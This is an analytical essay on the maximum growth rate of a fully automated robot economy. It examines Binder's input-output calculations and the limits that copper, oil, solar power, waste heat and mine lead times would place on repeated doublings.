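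But the robot stock would by then have grown 500-fold, and the calculation ignores how this would affect the cost of materials. Past cost reductions came in industries that could buy more steel and electricity without much affecting their price. The note's appendix also gives a more cautious estimate for the start, with the first doublings probably taking a few years.

### The maximum balanced growth rate

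An economy can't keep doubling its factories unless its mines, power stations and smelters double too. The maximum balanced growth rate is the fastest rate at which all of them can expand together if the economy reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s.

Suppose an economy produces only machines and materials. Building one machine a year takes 10 tonnes of materials and 0.6 of a machine in a factory. A machine in the mines and smelters produces 20 tonnes a year, so supplying the 10 tonnes takes another 0.5 of a machine. If 10% of all machines wear out each year, the maximum growth rate is

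**1 / (0.6 + 0.5) − 0.10 = 0.81 a year**

An economy with 1,100 machines would have 600 in factories and 500 in mines and smelters. Together they would build 1,000 machines a year. Of these, 110 would replace worn-out machines and 890 would add to the stock. At that rate, the stock would double in about ten months.

Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between factories and materials production. If 900 of the machines were in factories and only 200 produced materials, the economy would have enough material for just 400 new machines a year. Most of the factory machines would stand idle, and new machines would have to go to the mines first. Growth would start at 26% a year instead of 81%.

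The example also shows how poorer ore would slow such an economy. If each machine in the mines and smelters produced 10 tonnes a year instead of 20, the maximum growth rate would fall to 0.53 and the doubling time would lengthen to 16 months. The effect is large here because almost half of the machines produce materials. In a real economy, a much smaller share of equipment is in mines.

With many industries, the same reasoning gives

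**x = Ax + Dx + gKx**

where *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of yearly output. The solution gives the maximum growth rate *g* together with the mix of industries that can sustain it.

### Binder's calculation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised May 2026) solves this problem using official tables that divide the US economy into 398 industries. The table shows how the growth rate changes as he adds each cost. At "emergency" hours, every plant runs day and night with realistic maintenance breaks. The last column shows the rate if plants never stop.

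| Growth rate per year | Today's hours | Emergency hours | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With more expensive mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays before new capital is useful | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Robots are a minor cost. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A data-centre server costs $425,000, including its building and power supply, and he estimates that it could replace over a hundred workers. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which still means doubling every year and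 a half.

In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while ordinary machinery makes up 17%, sixteen times its present share. In a robot-driven boom, robots would mostly build the same sorts of equipment and buildings that people build now.

Allowing for depletion and for the time that new equipment and buildings take to become useful lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

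That rate still leaves nothing for people to consume. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model of how much a society should save:

**growth = (maximum growth − ρ) / η**

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting *ρ* to about 10% a year and *η* to 1.5 reproduces his results. Growth then falls to 0.32 a year, which doubles the economy every 2.2 years, with a little over half of net output reinvested. If people reinvested only a tenth of net output, growth would be nearer 6% a year.

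Binder has a good reason to expect more saving than that. If one country reinvests everything and grows at 0.8 a year, while a rival that starts out equal reinvests half, the first country will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. Countries that fear each other would find it hard to reinvest less. Within a country, the owners who save most would also soon own most of the machines.

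All these figures assume full automation, meaning that robots and AI can do every job in the economy. They also assume that the economy has finished shifting from consumer goods and services to heavy industry. In a later part of the series, Binder finds that this shift would take several years. Binder regards the figures as conservative because they assume no other new technology, but for anyone who doesn't already expect full automation, the first two assumptions make them a maximum.

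The model also assumes that each industry can double its output by doubling its inputs. It includes no fixed supply of ore or land, so Binder has to add the effects of scarcity separately. The growth rate before those additions therefore doesn't show that resources would be sufficient.

Binder and Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar both estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method, and both calculations rely on US government capital statistics. Binder's calculation is much better because it covers the whole supply chain. He also finds similar rates for other industrial countries.

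### What robots better than people would add

Binder's calculation requires only that robots match human workers. Stronger, faster or more precise robots would make labour cheaper still, but even free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Better robots would matter more if they got extra output from the machines around them. In the two-sector example, getting 25% more output from every machine would raise the growth rate from 0.81 to 1.04.

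Running equipment for more **hours** offers the clearest gain. Ordinary robots could staff a factory all night, and robots that repaired machines and changed tools faster than people would also reduce idle time. Binder's rates of 0.79 and 1.26 show how large the effect could be, and he expects a robot economy to fall between them. Harder use would wear out some equipment sooner. If all wear rose in proportion to output, the highest growth rates would be about nine percentage points lower.

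A robot's speed helps wherever a machine waits for a worker, as on many assembly lines and building sites. It does little for a blast furnace, where chemical reactions limit the rate of production. A robot's strength adds less than one might expect, because cranes and presses already do most heavy work, though it could still be useful in places that cranes can't reach.

Robots' precision would mainly save material, as described above. Their ability to work in hostile places would save on buildings as well as in deep mines, since robots don't need windows, heating or canteens. Construction makes up about a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so simpler buildings could help a good deal.

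### If some work stays human

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the most detailed case that incomplete automation would keep growth slow. They treat production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so that output depends mainly on the tasks done worst, the "weak links". Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

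**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They put it at 0.3. If AI took over all the work that people do at computers, about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output less than fourfold. This is the same calculation that earlier gave the cap set by a fixed supply of copper, with human work in place of the metal.

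The 18% figure assumes the office workers do nothing else once AI replaces them. Davidson and Hadshar think moving them into manual work could double physical output. The result is also sensitive to *σ*. If *σ* is 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating the same third of the economy more than triples output.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If automation continues much as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Incomes can become infinite partly because the model contains no natural resources.

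Their estimate of past automation is fragile. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that lower bound falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported. They describe the paper as preliminary.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Other economists have modelled nearer-term effects and found much smaller gains. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

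People who expect a boom mostly question how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The models conflict less than the forecasts, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth if machines can eventually do everything.

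It also matters which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten, negotiating a business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Only the rewiring is much like the work of building a factory. If care and teaching stayed human, they would take a growing share of spending and hold down measured GDP growth. The stock of machines could still double every year or two, and demand for copper would grow with it.

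Tasks that still needed people would eventually limit the growth of mines and factories. Suppose robots could do 95% of the work in heavy industry. If all the present workers moved to the remaining 5%, output could grow about twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before people became scarce again. Recruiting people from other industries would allow a few more doublings. A boom could therefore put great pressure on resources even if automation were incomplete.

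Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed a wider range of objections in their 2023 review for Epoch AI. According to Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy*, they accept that people may prefer human-made art, but doubt that anyone will care who assembled a phone if it is cheaper. They find it harder to dismiss the possibility that building capable robots will take much longer than people expect. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that it is too early to be highly confident.

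Lack of demand is unlikely to limit growth in the first few doublings, since bringing the whole world up to American living standards would take between two and three. It is a more reasonable worry later. At 0.32 a year, consumption would grow about a thousandfold in 22 years, and households seem unlikely to want a thousand times as many physical goods. Factories can sell machines to other factories for a while, but investors need some eventual use for them. Military competition could provide one, as could projects too large for governments to afford today.

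### What robots can do now

Robots in 2026 are far from able to do every physical job. About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most repeat a fixed set of movements in a carefully arranged space. Davidson and Hadshar note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Humanoid robots are meant to be more adaptable, and a few have done real factory work. The Californian company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They did one simple job and ran for about 1,250 hours over eleven months, roughly a sixth of the time available. Binder's calculation assumes robots that can do any job and work nearly all the time.

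Large manufacturers are still cautious. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus robot was still in development and not yet doing significant work in the company's factories. The same month, Hyundai said it planned to use Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, to sort parts at its factory in Georgia from 2028 and to assemble components from 2030.

Laboratory robots have become more versatile. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying unfamiliar kitchens, and later making espresso for 13 hours. This is impressive because robots have long struggled with new surroundings and soft or slippery objects. But they are still a long way from being able to install a transformer or repair a rock crusher a kilometre underground.

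In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that advanced AI would solve the remaining problems of dexterity fairly easily, and supports the case for rapid progress by pointing to AI systems that write software and prove new mathematical theorems. These systems are good evidence about cognitive work but weaker evidence about dexterity. Companies can train AI on an enormous amount of existing text and code, but must collect most data on physical work slowly and at some expense.

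Production would also have to grow. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, while carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Humanoid output would have to double nearly thirteen times to match that. The early doublings could each take much less than a year, because a small industry can draw parts and equipment from much larger ones, as American synthetic rubber producers did during World War II.

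## The materials and energy needed for repeated doublings

Thirteen thousand humanoid robots are too few to noticeably affect the market for steel or copper, but an economy ten times the size of today's would have an enormous effect. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in a little over three years. Forethought's estimate of how fast robots could multiply leaves out resource constraints for simplicity. Binder considers them in an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he estimates what it would take to supply an economy two, five and ten times today's size.

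### A budget for metals and fuels

Metals accumulate in buildings and machines, so Binder assumes that doubling everything people have built would take about as much metal as they have mined so far. From this he estimates how poor the ore would become and how much more equipment mines would need to produce each tonne. He makes a similar estimate for fuels from the amount people burned while building what now exists.

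The table gives the capital needed per tonne, barrel or cubic metre, relative to today.

| Material | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Oil | About 2 | Not possible | Not possible |
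| Natural gas | 1.3 | About 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

These figures assume no better mining technology, no substitution and no mining of the seabed.

Aluminium is the metal least likely to become scarce. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and if bauxite ran short, producers could extract it from clay or the ash from coal-fired power stations. The main constraint is the electricity needed for smelting.

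Binder also considers iron unconstrained at any plausible size of economy, because the richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest. This is slightly too confident, since a tenfold economy could use up the known resources. It would need about 270 billion tonnes of steel on top of the very roughly 30 billion tonnes already in the world's buildings, vehicles and machines, and known iron resources contain at least 260 billion tonnes. But miners who ran out of good ore could move to slightly worse rock without a sudden jump in costs, because iron makes up around 5% of ordinary rock and has no mineralogical barrier.

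Nickel is harder to supply. The highest-grade tenth of nickel resources contains only 1.7% of the metal, compared with 15–20% for iron and zinc. People have mined roughly 90 million tonnes of nickel so far, so an economy ten times larger would need about 800 million more. Resources on land are somewhat over 350 million tonnes, and the nodules in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone would add 270 million. Covering the rest would require finding new deposits or using less nickel, for example by making more of the stainless steels that contain none.

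### Copper

Copper is probably the most important constraint, and Binder's estimates for it are the most detailed.

| Size of economy | Copper mined in total (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | About 0.5% (average) | 1.0 |
| Twice as large | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Five times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

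The capital figures come from the rule that costs are inversely proportional to ore grade. The totals in the last two rows are five and ten times today's. Reaching the final total of 8,000 million tonnes would require mining another 7,200 million, but the resources Binder cites come to only 5,000 to 6,000 million.

Binder gives the tenfold total only as more than 5,000 million tonnes, and says his extrapolation probably breaks down at that point. Extracting all of the estimated copper resource would support an economy about eight times the present size, or three doublings. Further growth would require using less copper per unit of output or finding much more of it at depth.

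The copper resource would be just about enough for an economy ten times today's size if new equipment and buildings contained a quarter less copper than existing ones. If aluminium replaced copper in three fifths of new uses, that economy would need about 2,900 million additional tonnes of copper, which is less than a fivefold economy would need without substitution. Even then, the whole resource would support an economy only about 18 times today's size, a little over one doubling more than without substitution.

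The budget may also understate demand. Binder uses a scaled-up version of the existing economy as a rough model of one growing as fast as possible, which would contain far more machinery and electrical equipment. Switching from fuel to electricity also takes more copper. Today's solar farms contain nearly 3 tonnes of it per megawatt of peak capacity. Generating an average of 10 terawatts from solar, about enough to run today's economy on electricity, would take around 50 terawatts of peak capacity and 140 million tonnes of copper, or six years of mining at today's rate.

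### Why poorer ore has little effect on growth

Without metal depletion, the growth rate is 0.788 a year. Binder estimates that depletion lowers it by about 0.02, by multiplying the capital that each kind of mine needs by a factor and solving for the growth rate again.

| Growth rate per year if mines need | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
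| Iron, gold, silver and other metal ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |

The effect of metals is small because mines are a small part of what the economy has to reproduce. All mining together makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment, and most of its capital is in oil and gas. If 10% of all capital wears out each year, the copper row closely follows

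**growth = 0.888 / (1 + 0.0023 × (m − 1)) − 0.10**

where *m* is the number by which mining capital is multiplied. The figure 0.0023 is the share of the economy's capital that sits in these mines, about a quarter of 1%. Tripling a quarter of 1% adds only half a percent to the cost of building the economy again.

Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron and other ores about one and a half times as much. His table implies a loss closer to 0.01 than 0.02, so he rounded up. He also calls the figure an overestimate because it leaves out substitution.

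Another omission has the opposite effect. Binder accounts for the extra equipment that poorer ore requires, but not the extra energy. Copper production uses about 0.3% of the world's energy, so even tripling that energy use would add only about 0.6% to world demand, which would not change the conclusion.

A more serious limitation is that each row assumes mining costs rise only once, when in a boom they would keep rising with every doubling. The calculation is reliable for roughly the first three doublings, while miners still have ore to work. Beyond the mineralogical barrier, extracting copper might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If the capital needed rose by the same factor and nobody switched to another metal, the formula gives growth of about 0.6 a year at the lower multiple and 0.2 at the higher one, before counting the extra energy. Growth of 0.2 a year would still mean a doubling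 every three and a half years, but that is much slower than a doubling every eleven months.

### Gold and silver

A reader of Binder's first post pointed out that he had not examined gold or silver individually. The reader estimated, in a quick calculation, that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

The arithmetic is plausible. Gold makes up about four parts per billion of the crust, so producing the roughly 3,300 tonnes that miners now supply each year from ordinary rock would require more than 800 billion tonnes of it, almost eight times the mass of everything the world now extracts. Binder's model also groups these metals with iron and assumes that all of them need about one and a half times as much capital. That assumption is reasonable for iron but hardly reflects the geology of gold.

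The reader accepted that people would use less of a material as its price rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics. Electronics uses only about 270 tonnes of gold a year, and people already hold more than 200,000 tonnes as jewellery, coins and bars. If that use doubled every year, those stocks would last nine or ten years. Chipmakers have also replaced gold with copper in much of the fine wiring that connects chips to their packages.

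Silver is a better example of a possible bottleneck, because industry uses more than half of the supply and solar cells alone take about a sixth. Manufacturers can make solar cell contacts from copper instead, though this is harder and few do it on a large scale. Scarcity of either metal would therefore probably lead to redesigned products rather than a cap on growth.

### Why oil runs short first

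By the end of 2024 people had extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable with current technology.

Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into today's equipment and structures, which implies about 500 billion barrels. Investment makes up about a quarter of world GDP, and the industries that supply it use one and a half to two times the average energy per dollar. Building everything again would take another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever people burned for transport and heating in the meantime. He puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels.

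One doubling is therefore possible, but it would use half or more of the remaining oil. Producers in the Middle East can break even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $55 for American shale, $65 for Canadian oil sands and $90 for the Arctic. A growing economy would have to rely increasingly on the expensive sources.

An economy five times its present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, about twice what is left. On the same figures, the oil would run out when the economy was between two and a half and three times its present size. Heating oil shale, a rock that contains the raw material of oil, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, but that would still not be enough for a tenfold economy.

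The reader who asked about gold and silver also raised fair objections to this estimate. Producers have turned coal and gas into liquid fuel commercially. Smelters and power stations also run mostly on fuels other than oil, so oil's share in building things may be less than a third. Binder replied that he was describing only what would happen with today's production methods, and that many substitutes exist. The oil budget therefore supports a conclusion about which fuels would be used, but not about growth in general.

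Gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of it. On Binder's figures, an economy five times as large would bring that to roughly half, and one ten times as large to 88%. Coal is so plentiful that geology would not limit a boom, though miners would have to dig deeper. Surface mines in Wyoming and Montana produce 29 tonnes per hour of labour, while underground mines in Appalachia produce 2.4. Robots would make that difference in labour much less important, but they would not reduce the carbon dioxide from burning coal.

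### What switching to electricity costs

Binder also calculates how fast the economy could grow if a single source supplied all its power and electricity replaced every fuel. He assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because engines waste most of the energy in their fuel. Electricity demand then rises by 42%. The columns use actual costs for 2023 and US government projections for later years.

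| Growth rate per year with | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The comparable growth rate with fossil fuels is 0.79 a year, but an economy could not sustain it because oil and gas would become more expensive to produce. If oil and gas fields needed five times as much capital, growth would be 0.58 a year. Growth using solar power with batteries at 2030 costs is only 0.13 a year lower than that.

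The reader who questioned the oil budget also objected that four hours of storage is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. If battery costs rose in proportion to the hours covered, twelve hours of storage would reduce the 2030 growth rate from 0.45 to roughly 0.25, or a doubling every three years. An economy would probably avoid some of this slowdown by running the plants that use the most power only during the day, though they would then stand idle at night. It could also build nuclear power stations, which need no storage, but their growth rate of 0.50 leaves out construction delays, which are notoriously long.

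The slowdown is larger in the fourth part of the series, where switching to present-day solar panels lowers Binder's maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to 0.48 and lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to seventeen.

The results after the switch are not directly comparable because the starting points of 0.79 and 1.15 describe different imagined economies. Both assume robots and long working hours, but the later calculation also removes equipment and buildings that exist only to serve human workers. With less other capital in that economy, the heavy investment in solar panels is a larger burden by comparison. The proportional loss is 58% in the later calculation and between 14% and 53% for solar in the earlier one, depending on storage and on whether 2023 or 2030 costs are used. Electrification with roughly today's technology could plausibly halve the speed of the boom, a far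 greater drag than Binder finds for metals.

### How energy payback time bounds growth

Solar power slows growth so much because panels take a long time to produce as much energy as was used to make them. This time is called the energy payback time. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose an economy devotes all its power to building more panels. Each unit of generating capacity takes as much energy to build as it produces in the payback time *T*, so in a short period the fleet can grow by at most that period divided by *T*. Hence

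**maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time**

With a payback time of ten days, capacity could grow by at most 10% a day and would double in about a week. Growth would be slower than this because some power has to go to other uses and panels wear out.

The same reasoning applies to every industry, because steelworks contain steel and machine tools are made with other machine tools. Binder uses the American industrial tables to calculate how long each industry would need to produce enough output to replace its capital, including indirect inputs.

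| Industry | Payback time now | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With solar power, the electricity industry takes about twenty times as long to reproduce itself as any other industry. Its payback time alone limits the growth rate to 0.64 a year, and including the rest of the economy lowers the rate to 0.48.

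Better panels could recover much of the loss. A power system that generated the energy used to build it in about a month, as the present one does, would bring the growth rate back to roughly 1.15. Further improvements would help less. Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, because the economy would still have to make machine tools and steel.

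### A solar system designed to be copied quickly

Binder then estimates how short the payback time could be if engineers designed a solar power system for rapid copying instead of a long life. The estimate is speculative, since nobody has built such a system and he allows for decades of engineering progress.

His panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, convert about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Most of the energy needed to make the film goes into the plastic and the barriers that keep out moisture.

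Making a square metre of solar film takes about 4 megajoules. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would generate that much energy in a little over a day. Making the cables, converters and batteries adds much more to the energy needed.

| System | Payback time with today's materials processes | At the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
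| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 km of power lines, no storage | 12 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km of power lines, with storage | 10 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km of power lines, no storage | 43 days | 15 days |

Storage shortens the payback time at long distances because a line that carries steady power needs less metal than one that has to handle a surge at noon.

These figures leave out the factories. At ordinary growth rates this hardly matters, since a factory spreads the energy used to build it over decades of production. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are only weeks old and have produced very little. The payback time therefore gets longer as growth gets faster:

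**payback time = T₀ + S × growth rate**

For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, *T₀* is 10.4 days and *S*, which reflects how much energy the factories embody, is 154 days squared. If the growth rate is one divided by the payback time, the system grows 5.4% a day and doubles in 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to build factories and process materials lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. With factories that need as much capital as today's, but without those delays, doubling would take about a month.

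The system may not work as described, for several reasons. Perovskite degrades easily in damp air, and a thin film would have to survive a year of wind, dust and hail. One of the catalysts in the proposed iron-air batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder designed the system with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 and used a later version to estimate the factories' size and construction time. No outside engineer appears to have checked the result.

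The general conclusion could hold even if his estimate is far off. If the real payback time were ten times as long, it would still be about three and a half months, far shorter than a year and a half. But the estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, could be more constraining.

The films also use scarce elements. Making enough film to supply 18 terawatts, the world's present energy use, would take only 16 million tonnes of copper. Supplying 100 terawatts would take more iodine and caesium than the known reserves contain, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Supplying 1,000 terawatts would take twice the world's tin reserves and 884 million tonnes of copper.

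Binder's own figures suggest that copper would become a problem before the panels covered most of the land, which is sooner than he says. He lists copper resources here as 1,500 million tonnes, apparently counting only deposits that geologists have identified. The power system alone would use that up at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered a little over a quarter of all land. With undiscovered deposits included, as in the first part of his series, the copper would last until panels covered almost all the land, but only if nothing else needed any.

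### Sunlight and land

Covering all the land on Earth with these panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times present energy use and enough for slightly more than eight doublings. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 174,000 terawatts, enough for thirteen doublings.

Neither figure is a realistic target. The land figure is what all 149 million square kilometres would yield if every part, including Antarctica, were as sunny as a good solar farm site, and it leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. The sunlight figure assumes that people capture all of the sunlight, including what falls on the oceans, and lose no energy in conversion. Using panels that are 25% efficient would reduce the sunlight figure by two doublings.

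Deserts, bare rock and other barren land are a more sensible place to put panels. They cover about 28 million square kilometres, and covering them with panels would supply around 1.1 petawatts, enough for six doublings. The table shows how many years it would take to reach each limit if energy use grew as fast as output.

| Growth rate per year | Barren land (1.1 petawatts) | All land (6 petawatts) | All sunlight (174 petawatts) |
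|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (everything reinvested) | 7 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| 0.45 (solar power with batteries) | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.32 (some output consumed) | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.03 (ordinary growth) | 140 | 190 | 310 |

Energy use might grow more slowly than output. An electric economy wastes less energy than one that runs on combustion engines, which could allow about one extra doubling of output without more energy. But a boom would consist largely of making metals and machines, which takes a lot of energy, so the gradual decoupling of energy use from output in recent decades is unlikely to continue.

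### Carbon dioxide and waste heat

If the boom ran on fossil fuels, the atmosphere would limit it much earlier. On Binder's figures, using them to grow the economy fivefold would mean burning all the remaining oil, 300 trillion cubic metres of gas and at least 500 billion tonnes of coal. That would release about 2,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than people have emitted from fossil fuels so far, and warm the planet by roughly another degree. Growing the economy tenfold would add about two degrees. If the economy doubled every year, all of this would happen within four years.

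Carbon dioxide would limit growth only if people chose to restrict emissions, because the gas would not stop the machines from working. People could also remove it from the air later. At 2 megawatt-hours per tonne, removing 2,300 billion tonnes would take nearly thirty times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. This is impossible today, but an economy that had doubled six times could do it in about six months by devoting all its power to it.

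An economy run on solar power would still emit carbon dioxide, because making cement drives the gas out of limestone, whatever the source of heat. An economy a hundred times as large that used as much cement per unit of output as today's would release about 160 billion tonnes a year this way, four times the world's current emissions from fossil fuels. Cement works would have to capture the gas, or builders would need another material.

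Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Today's 18 terawatts add about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, too little to matter. Each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by around 0.8°C. If the energy came from nuclear power, 1 petawatt would cause about 1.5°C of warming, and 6 petawatts about 9°C.

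Solar panels also add heat, even though they use energy that would have reached the Earth anyway. Pale desert sand reflects a third or more of the sunlight that falls on it, while a panel reflects perhaps a tenth. Covering a desert with panels would therefore add at least as much heat as the panels supplied in electricity. Panels that reflected the wavelengths they couldn't use would reduce this heating, as would whitening other surfaces.

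Waste heat would probably become a serious concern after about six doublings, roughly when barren land would run short. Shulman's view that waste heat is the hardest limit to engineer around therefore seems right for an economy confined to the Earth. Because the oceans take decades to warm fully, a boom could pass a safe level of waste heat years before people felt the full effect.

Copper would run short earlier, after about three doublings, unless other metals replaced it. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the robot population well before raw materials do, but this is correct only if such substitutions succeed. Even so, three doublings would make the economy eight times as large, and six would make it more than sixty times as large. The world took most of the two centuries since industrialisation to grow sixtyfold, while an economy growing at Binder's rates would do so in seven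 to thirteen years.

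## Whether supply could expand fast enough

Enough copper ore may exist for three doublings of the economy, but mines would have to extract it fast enough. Doubling the world's stock of copper would take about 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at today's rate, so doubling it in one year would take about 35 times today's mine output.

If scrap supplies little of the metal, an economy that uses copper in its present proportions needs

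**yearly mining = growth rate × copper already in use**

Today's mines add about 3% a year to the copper stock, enough for an economy growing at 3%. Growth at 0.59 a year, Binder's rate with everything reinvested, would require about 20 times as much mining from the first day, and growth at 0.32 a year about 11 times as much. If aluminium replaced copper in three fifths of new uses, these multiples would fall to about 8 and 4.5.

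Mining would have to expand ahead of everything else. Even if copper output began doubling every year tomorrow, the world's stock of copper would take about four years and eight months to double, or about six and a half years if the first new mines took two years to open.

### How long it takes to open a mine

Two years would be very quick by present standards. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) studied 232 mines and projects for the data company S&P Global. The 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years from discovery to production. The 29 that had not yet opened are expected to take nearly 30 years, based on their owners' plans or Manalo's estimates.

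Manalo's comparison, in which 30 years is five times the 1990s average, exaggerates the trend because his sample contains only deposits discovered since 1990. A mine that opened in 1996 therefore can't have taken more than about six years. An earlier study, Manalo (2024), is probably a better guide because it included mines discovered in the 1980s. It found that the average rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–23.

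Crux Investor, a site for mining investors, reports how S&P Global divides an average of 16.3 years.

| Stage | Average time | What robots could change |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies, including much of the permitting | 12.3 years | Drill and test many places at once |
| Wait between the final study and construction, mostly for finance and permits | 1.7 years | Little directly |
| Construction | 2.3 years | Work day and night with larger crews |

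Construction takes only about a seventh of the time from discovery to opening, so building faster would not help much by itself. But companies do not work continuously through the other 14 years. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine opened 32 years after its discovery, and seven of those years came after its final study was finished, while its owners struggled to raise money. Investors in a boom would have far more money, but they would put it into mines only if copper became expensive enough for mines to compete with the returns on robot factories.

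Companies also spend very little on looking for ore. S&P Global (2026) puts exploration budgets for all metals except iron at $12.4 billion in 2025, about 0.01% of world GDP. The share of these budgets spent on searching new areas was the lowest on record. A boom could multiply exploration many times, and much of the work could happen in parallel.

Some steps must still happen in order. Geologists use the results from one round of drilling to decide where to drill next, and environmental surveys often have to cover every season. Only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft, so a thousand robots can't dig it a thousand times faster than one. The Kakula deposit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is next to an area its owners already knew well, was discovered in 2016 and began production in 2021. With robots, two or three years seems possible for a similar deposit if nobody has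 to wait for approval.

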